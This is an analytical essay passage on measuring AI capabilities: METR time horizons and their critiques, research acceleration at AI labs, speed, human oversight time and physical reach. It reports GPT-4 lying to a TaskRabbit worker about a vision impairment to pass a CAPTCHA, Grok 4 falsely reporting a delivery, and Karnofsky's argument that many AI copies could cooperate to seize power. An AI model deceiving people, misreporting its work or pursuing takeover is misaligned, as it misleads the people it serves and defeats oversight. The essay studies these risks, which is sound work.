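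Other evidence counts against the simplest version of a constant failure rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would predict 93 minutes at 80%. (METR's curve fits only because it allows a gentler slope, of about 0.4.)

Repeated runs of the same task also have the same result more often than chance would predict. GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run near the horizon had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. So tasks of similar length differ in difficulty for a model,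 and retrying a failed task helps less than it would if failures were just bad luck.

### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks that take people two hours, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model can do any two hours' worth of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

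The people in the comparison are also new to the job. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for years might need much less time.

### How fast horizons have grown

In METR's first results, from March 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. An exponential trend fitted those data much better than a straight line.

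By early 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks, so METR moved to version 1.1 of the suite. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But only 5 of those 31 had measured human times, and METR estimated the others. The changes shifted some models' time horizons substantially, as the table shows in minutes.

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Interval for version 1.1 |
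|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

With the new tasks, estimated time horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so growth since 2023 looked faster, with a doubling every 131 days instead of 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the task suite, though both versions of the suite show very rapid growth.

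The new suite soon became too easy to measure the best models precisely. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 soon had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the earlier forecast much too conservative but didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task in a suite, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky runs can change the estimate a lot.

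Small choices in the calculation also matter more in this range. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, some recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published results from a new suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that this progress was becoming harder to measure.

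The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which test judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on judgement than on coding. In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

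Models are getting better at designing tests, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But such ratings don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

A likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder for a computer to check whether a new research direction was a good choice, and people may not know for years.

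### Whether the human times are good enough

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or threaten human survival. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers.

METR has limited data on how long people take. It typically has about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

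ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters. METR leaves failed attempts out of the average. If one person solves a task in an hour and two others give up after five hours, METR would record a one-hour task, which seems too short. Accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

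The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, and the months between doublings would stay the same.

An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, for example, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and horizons would really be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Still, Witkin's objection about the sample seems a much better reason to doubt any particular horizon than to doubt that horizons are growing quickly.

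His objection about realism is harder to answer, and METR largely accepts it. Kwa and colleagues listed systematic differences between their tasks and ordinary work. A computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

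Some dangerous work resembles METR's tasks quite closely, so "almost nothing" goes too far, especially for judging risk. Someone trying to exploit a flaw in a program can usually tell whether the attempt worked, and an intruder in an unfamiliar network knows about as little of it as a new contractor would. The resemblance is weaker for an attack that has to stay hidden, because one mistake may set off an alarm, while mistakes in METR's tasks rarely carry a penalty.

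Developers could also train for the benchmark. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for late-2025 models. A company that trained its model on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems might get one or two more of these tasks right and significantly lengthen the model's horizon. Larger task suites make this harder, but a small lead is still weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

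### Whether longer tasks are really harder

Human times, even if measured perfectly, would be useful only if they predicted which tasks are hard for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared that with the human time. METR assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data.

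The time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty for models well overall, but tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult on average. A model that could do the 2-minute tasks was therefore already close to doing the 30-minute ones. This made going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

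This is a concrete case of Lewis's complaint that equal steps on a capability scale needn't be equal gains. The effect on METR's recent results is limited, because the horizons that changed most under the new analysis were those of models from roughly the GPT-4 era, at 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated the models' general ability on the suite separately from human time and then rescaled it, the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. So METR's figures seem to be good for comparing models' software abilities, even where the number of minutes isn't quite right.

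The result is more worrying for the future, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks that take a person a week or a month. If difficulty levels off again, horizons would shoot up without much change in ability, and if it rises steeply, they would barely move. To find out, METR would need reliable human times for very long tasks, and these are slow and expensive to collect.

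On other sets of tasks, human time sometimes predicts AI success much less well. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, gave an example in a list of limitations that METR (2026) published in January. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with known prices, and found that a job's price didn't correlate with the models' success. Price should be a decent stand-in for the hours an engineer would need, and Kwa couldn't explain the result. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of paid work.

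*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives one reason why human working time can understate how hard a task is for an AI agent. It tests agents on everyday computer work that requires seeing the screen and clicking in the right places. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76% were also hard for the agents, which fits METR's approach. But 44% of the tasks that people found easy were hard for the agents too. Short, routine jobs stayed difficult when they required precise timing or careful checking of what was on the screen. People hardly notice these demands, so they add little to the human time.

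### What happens on real research work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks that their own researchers need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, sorts these tasks by how long a person would need to do them.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

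These are large gains in seven months, but far smaller than many people would expect from METR's chart. Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours early in the year.

As a rough calculation, we can treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's type of curve through each month's two success rates. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. That is a little slower than the doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) that METR found for growth since 2023, but still very fast.

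The same curves give 80% horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete may hardly have grown. This second result is much less certain, because it extends a curve based on two points to tasks far shorter than either.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data and a comparable chart from Google DeepMind. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for failures that may not have been the agents' fault, such as ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. (Its close match with the calculation above is therefore partly a coincidence.)

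Naam compares these figures with the horizons predicted from the Epoch index, which were roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google. Those predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and may have done a similar job recently. Naam reports an estimate that a specialist can be as much as ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. At that ratio, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could count as a task of 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. Even if the factor of ten applied everywhere, the predictions would still be about three times too long for OpenAI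 and four times too long for Google.

Ambiguity probably explains some of what remains. METR writes its tasks so that a stranger can tell exactly what would count as success. But a researcher might ask an agent to "clean up the results from yesterday's run". A colleague would know which results matter and how tidy they need to be, while the agent may have to guess, and if it guesses wrong it fails, however good its code is. Naam's adjustment covers only some of these cases, and his figures depend on the size of the adjustment.

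The mix of tasks also affects the measured success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%).

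The mixture of jobs affects the overall success rate. A hypothetical group that gives its agents equal numbers of monitoring jobs and serving-code jobs might have a success rate of 52%. If only a fifth of the jobs were monitoring, the same agents would have a rate of 36%. The mixture may also change as agents improve. If researchers give agents only the easy jobs at first and then add harder ones of the same length, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

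Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do in the real world. He is right that it misleads people who use it to predict how much of a researcher's job an agent can take over. The companies' own data are a much better guide to that, so an assessor who wants to know whether AI is about to automate AI research should rely more on them. But I don't think those data refute the benchmark, which measures success on self-contained tasks with a clear goal. Such tasks are probably closer to the work of finding and exploiting a flaw in someone else's software, so the benchmark may be better evidence about that risk.

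### Time horizon and general intelligence

The t-AGI definition comes close to measuring general intelligence in hours, since it uses the time limit at which a system still beats experts on *most* cognitive tasks. METR's headline horizon covers software and related technical work, so a model with a 12-hour horizon isn't a 12-hour AGI.

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Kwa writes in a list of limitations that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the same ratio applied to a model with a 12-hour software horizon, its horizon on such visual tasks would be 7 to 18 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

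An engineer who can finish a 12-hour programming job can also complete tasks on an ordinary website that take longer than 18 minutes. A model with a long software horizon or a high general score doesn't necessarily have the other abilities a person with the same result would have.

Horizons loosely track general intelligence. METR found similar exponential growth in the other domains it examined, although horizon lengths differed greatly between domains. Software horizons also rise fairly regularly with the Epoch index. So a language model with a longer software horizon will usually be better at other things too.

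A software horizon doesn't show how long a task the model can manage in biology or persuasion. Each domain would need its own tasks and human completion times, and someone would first have to check that the tasks which take people longer are also harder for models.

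## Working speed: how fast a system acts and what speed adds to risk

A time horizon describes how long a task takes people, so it leaves out how long the system takes. "Fast" can mean that a system responds quickly at each step, that it finishes whole tasks quickly, or that many copies of it together produce a lot of work. A system can be fast in one of these senses without being fast in the others.

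### Delay, completion time and total output

If an agent needs $n$ steps to do a task, and each step takes $d$ seconds for the model to choose and $w$ seconds for a tool to run, then the agent finishes in

$$T = n(d + w).$$

Suppose agent A takes 1 second to choose each step and agent B takes 10, and their tools always need another 2 seconds per step. A keeps trying things that don't work and needs 600 steps, so it takes half an hour. B needs only 50 steps and finishes in 10 minutes, although each step takes it longer. But if a company can run 100 copies of A for the price of 10 copies of B, the copies of A will finish 200 tasks an hour and the copies of B only 60.

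METR attributes the speed advantage of real AI agents over people largely to the agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things.

Which speed matters depends on the danger. A short delay matters if the system has to react to a defender's moves, and a short completion time matters if an attack could be over before anyone notices it. For mass fraud, total output probably matters most.

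Total output can grow greatly without any single agent becoming faster. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents went from working half an eight-hour workday per researcher per day to working 5.7 such workdays. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least 16.

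### Whether faster minds are more intelligent

Speed doesn't strictly track intelligence across all systems. A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers before a person has finished copying them down, but it can do almost nothing else, while Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Speed might still correlate with intelligence among similar systems, and psychologists have tested for this correlation in people for decades.

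In 2008, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies covering more than 50,000 people and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between mental speed and intelligence. Differences in speed therefore account for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in intelligence scores.

The link is stronger for inspection time, which is the shortest glimpse of two lines on a screen that a person needs to reliably tell which is longer. They can take as long as they like to answer. In 2001, Jennifer Grudnik and John Kranzler combined the existing studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between shorter inspection times and intelligence, or 0.51 after correcting for measurement error and unrepresentative samples. Even the higher figure leaves about three quarters of the variation in intelligence unexplained.

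Speed is more complicated to measure on harder problems because people can work faster by accepting more mistakes. Suppose Ana gets 20 of 40 questions right in 10 minutes and Ben gets 36 right in 30 minutes. Ana gets more right answers per minute, but Ben may be the only one who can do the hard questions.

Wim van der Linden's 2007 model therefore gives each person an ability, which predicts right answers, and a separate speed, which predicts how long they take:

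$$\ln T_{ij} = \beta_j - \tau_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the time person $i$ spends on question $j$, $\beta_j$ is how time-consuming the question is, $\tau_i$ is the person's speed, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation. Someone whose $\tau$ is higher by 0.69 typically takes half as long. Researchers estimate the correlation between ability and speed from the data instead of assuming that able people are fast, and they have found positive correlations on some tests and negative ones on others.

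In 2023, Michael Schirner and colleagues found both patterns in one group of 650 people who had taken a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People with higher scores were faster on easy questions but slower on hard ones, where they also made fewer mistakes. In the researchers' simulations of the participants' brains, networks whose regions were less synchronised settled on an answer before they had processed all the evidence. This is a plausible explanation, but the real people may have slowed down for a different reason.

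Language models have a similar trade-off, since many of them do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. Users can often choose among a range of speeds and accuracies for the same model. An assessor who tests it only at its fastest setting may underestimate its ability, and one who tests it only at its slowest may underestimate how quickly it can do easy but harmful things.

### Whether enough speed can replace quality

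In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a system could greatly exceed human thinking. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

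Bostrom imagines a simulated human brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. But it would spend most of its time waiting for physical events, because even a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the floor.

He thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they might be able to achieve the same things. In the short run, he expects a quality superintelligence to solve some problems that the others can't. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993 when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

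The physicist David Deutsch argues, by contrast, that people can already understand anything that can be explained, so a machine could exceed them only in speed and memory. If he is right, the comparison with a dog is unfair, because humans, unlike dogs, can understand any explanation. But some insights within human reach might take a person a million years. For judging risk, somebody who needs that long to find a flaw in a defence might as well be unable to find it.

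How far speed can replace quality also depends on the problem. If each move in a game multiplies the possibilities by ten, a program made a million times faster can look only six moves further ahead. Choosing better which moves to ignore could help far more. When DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

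Speed is a better substitute for ability when answers are easy to check, because a fast system can make many attempts and keep any that works. Extra attempts don't help if the system can't do the task at all or repeats the same mistake every time, as GPT-5 seemed to do on some of METR's tasks.

### Many copies of a human-level system

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. He reasoned that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

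A calculation with round numbers shows where such a figure can come from. If training takes $10^{30}$ operations and a copy needs $10^{14}$ operations a second, then the training computers could support

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds}$$

of work by a single copy. That is about 300 million years, or one year for each of 300 million copies. The same computing power might instead run 3 million copies at a hundred times the speed, which would be better for work where each step depends on the last.

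Karnofsky compares this population with the world's workforce and armies. He thinks humanity would be in serious trouble if so many systems with human skills all wanted to take power, even if none was a genius. They could earn money, recruit human allies and set up computers that nobody else could switch off. His argument is about what they could do if they tried, and whether they would try is a question of propensity.

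One objection is that other people would have AI too, so no group of systems could dominate. Karnofsky replies that this helps only if those other systems side with humans. If developers made the same mistake in training all the systems, the systems might have more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on a widespread training failure as well as on the number of systems.

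The copies might also be less effective than the same number of people. They would share blind spots, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all. It is hard to get even a few thousand people to work towards one goal, though identical copies may find this easier. Current systems are also much better at coding than at judgement, so a hundred million of them could still lack a skill needed for a takeover.

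These objections make the size of the danger very uncertain, but they don't show that only a superhuman intelligence could be dangerous. Karnofsky seems right that an assessor has to know how many copies of a system someone can run and how fast they run, as well as how clever each one is.

### Why a faster part may not make the whole much faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI can do 90 of them fifty times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 1.8, but the other 10 don't change, so the project now takes 11.8 hours. It has become about 8.5 times faster, not fifty. In general, if AI makes a share $p$ of a job $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

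$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even if the 90 hours took no time at all, the project would be only 10 times faster. Cutting the slow 10 hours to 5 would save more time, since the project would then take 6.8 hours, almost 15 times faster than at the start.

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is a good test of this idea because it covers both how much faster staff thought they worked and how quickly the company's models improved. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In informal polls, staff guessed on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what they had reported a few months earlier.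 But scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

Amdahl's law can reconcile the two numbers. If AI made 52% of the work that limits Anthropic's progress twelve times faster and did not speed up the rest, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of work. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. But an experiment that takes only an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

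The law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, though, and researchers don't. They write more code when code becomes cheap. Kwa (2026) models this using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. (These are Kwa's own conclusions, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with them.) If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, his simplest model gives a gain in the researcher's output of

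$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

Research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when researchers produce more. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55. A gain of 2.8 in output then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, close to what METR found. A true gain of 12 would make it almost four times as fast. If the formula is roughly right, bottlenecks explain part of the gap between 12 and 1.9, and exaggerated guesses explain much of the rest.

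Even the eightfold increase in code overstates the gain in productivity, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some of the code may be longer than it needs to be, and some does things that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. If AI lets a programmer write such code 20 times faster, but the code is only 5% as valuable as ordinary code that would take just as long to write by hand, the programmer has gained nothing.

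The figure of 1.9 is uncertain too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, most of which fit the data about equally well. The size of an acceleration depends on what counts as an equal step, which is the problem Lewis raised about capability scales. Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

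In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and, with much less confidence, attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR relied on most heavily.

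OpenAI's figures show an even larger gap between activity and progress. Its agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold, while its frontier models gained 16.4 points a year on its own version of the Epoch index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field. These numbers cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the comparison is rough. Much of the agents' work is also too recent to have affected a finished model. But OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures of activity, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* mentions a shortage of computing power as one possible limit on experiments.

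### Why people misjudge how much faster they are

There was already good evidence that people can badly misjudge their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI use for each of 246 tasks. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

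That trial is now out of date because its tools were much weaker than today's. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced working time by 18% for programmers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they did not submit some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the results probably underestimate the benefit. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each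 task had taken.

So the first trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today, but it is still a strong reason to distrust the twelvefold figure, which came from staff voting with emoji on Slack. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had objected to an earlier staff survey because its answers didn't correspond to any clear measure of speed-up. METR (2026) tries to make such answers more useful by asking about gains in speed and value separately, but warns that people still struggle to answer accurately.

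### Speed and the time left for human checking

A system can be dangerous because of its speed even if it isn't intelligent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down and most of the way back up in about half an hour. The fall in an important futures market stopped after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to return, and it didn't require making the trading programs less intelligent.

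AI agents create a similar problem for the people who supervise them. At 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, each OpenAI researcher is responsible for about 46 hours of agent work a day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking that work would have about 10 minutes for each hour of it. TechRadar reports that the agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. A second AI system could do some of the checking, but people would then need to know whether that system is reliable.

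Faster progress also leaves outside assessors less time. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models would improve as much during METR's 11-week study as they used to in 21 weeks. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast, but said in a private version that it plausibly was. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

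Too little time to check targets could be deadly in war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February 2026. One person checking 1,000 targets in that time would have had less than a minute and a half for each, while 50 teams working in parallel could have spent more than an hour on each, so the number of strikes alone isn't enough to tell how carefully people checked the targets.

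In the same war, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

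Not all of the proposed causes involve speed. A slow, careful process can still pick the wrong building if the intelligence is outdated, although more time gives people a better chance to check that intelligence against a recent picture. People can also ignore a warning they have plenty of time to act on. Speed would be a more convincing explanation if military records showed that the reviewers had only a minute or two for this target, or that they almost never rejected targets the system proposed.

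## Physical reach: robots, laboratories and human hands

Maven affected the physical world through the armed forces that acted on its output. Most AI systems have no body, but they can cause physical events by controlling machines, paying or persuading people, or advising users who already want something done.

### What belongs to the system and what to its circumstances

Suppose the same model helps to repair three boilers by sending commands to a repair robot in one house, hiring a plumber for another, and explaining the job to the owner of the third. Writing good commands, briefing a plumber and explaining clearly are capabilities, while the robot, the money for the plumber and the owner's steady hands are circumstances. If one of these circumstances is missing, the repair that depends on it fails, however good the model is.

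A model's capabilities can change its circumstances, though. If a model has no money but can earn some, hiring a plumber is among what Sharkey and colleagues call its reachable capabilities. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat a lack of money as a permanent limit.

People have already done physical work for an AI model. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office while people did the physical work. In 2023, testers working with OpenAI had GPT-4 ask a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The worker did this task on a computer, but a similar request might have persuaded someone to do a physical task, such as posting a parcel.

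When AI gives advice, the result depends heavily on the user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the expertise, money and equipment a person already has to the rungs of a ladder. AI can add some rungs, but the person also needs the ones it can't supply. The same advice may therefore be useless to a novice but enough for a well-equipped laboratory.

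### Whether general AI needs a body

Steve Wozniak, a cofounder of Apple, proposed a test of general AI in which a machine enters an unfamiliar home and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee, water, a mug and the coffee maker, and work out how to use them. The forecasting site Metaculus also includes a physical task in a question about when general AI will arrive. Given written instructions and "appropriate actuators", the system must be able to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari. Another Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, doesn't include this condition.

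People do much of their work with their hands, so a system that can't do any of it seems less than general. This is one reason to require a body. Another is that a system can't easily prepare for an unfamiliar kitchen by memorising answers. A vending machine can make coffee, but only with its own ingredients in their usual places.

By contrast, definitions such as Hendrycks and colleagues' exclude physical ability in order to measure cognitive ability. A paralysed physicist would fail Wozniak's test, and a robot that failed it might pass once somebody fitted a better gripper, with no change to its software.

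Metaculus's wording is a sensible compromise for measuring intelligence, because the system is given hands and judged on whether it can use them. Anyone assessing risk also has to find out whether the system has such hands or could get them.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. His explanation, now known as part of Moravec's paradox, was that animals have been evolving to see and move better for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to people although they require an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because human brains aren't well adapted to it.

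For language models, the gap may also be due to training data. People have written down a great deal of algebra but have rarely recorded how hard each finger presses on a cup. If this is the main cause, the gap should shrink as developers collect more data from robots.

The time horizons of 2025 models fit the paradox well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a two-minute horizon for making coffee, while METR had measured its software horizon at a little under two hours, more than 50 times as long. If a person takes five minutes to make a pot of coffee, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 would put the model's chance of success at about 31%.

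That ratio is similar to the gap between software tasks and tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, which Kwa, writing for METR, attributes partly to poor perception. Since that gap appears even in tasks that don't require a body, a better robot arm might not help much with making coffee. However, the ratio is a rough figure based on one chore and one model.

### Language models in charge of robots

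Robotics companies often use a language model to plan and a second model to turn each step of the plan into movements of joints and grippers. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planner. It gave six language models control of a small wheeled robot that could drive, take photographs, read a map and exchange messages with people. The robot had no arms, so it didn't need a second model.

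Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs split the job of bringing someone butter into five parts and also tested the whole delivery. Each model tried each task five times. Three people operated the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building in advance. The table shows how often the three best models and the people succeeded.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
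|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| **Average** | **40%** | **37%** | **30%** | **95%** |

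None of these tasks needed dexterity. Models got lost or chose a straight line to the target without accounting for walls. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived, then drove away six seconds later. Five attempts are too few for a precise success rate, and even Claude's 60% for route planning seems to have been luck, because failed attempts happened to carry the robot round a corner. But the gap between 40% and 95% is too large to be explained by luck.

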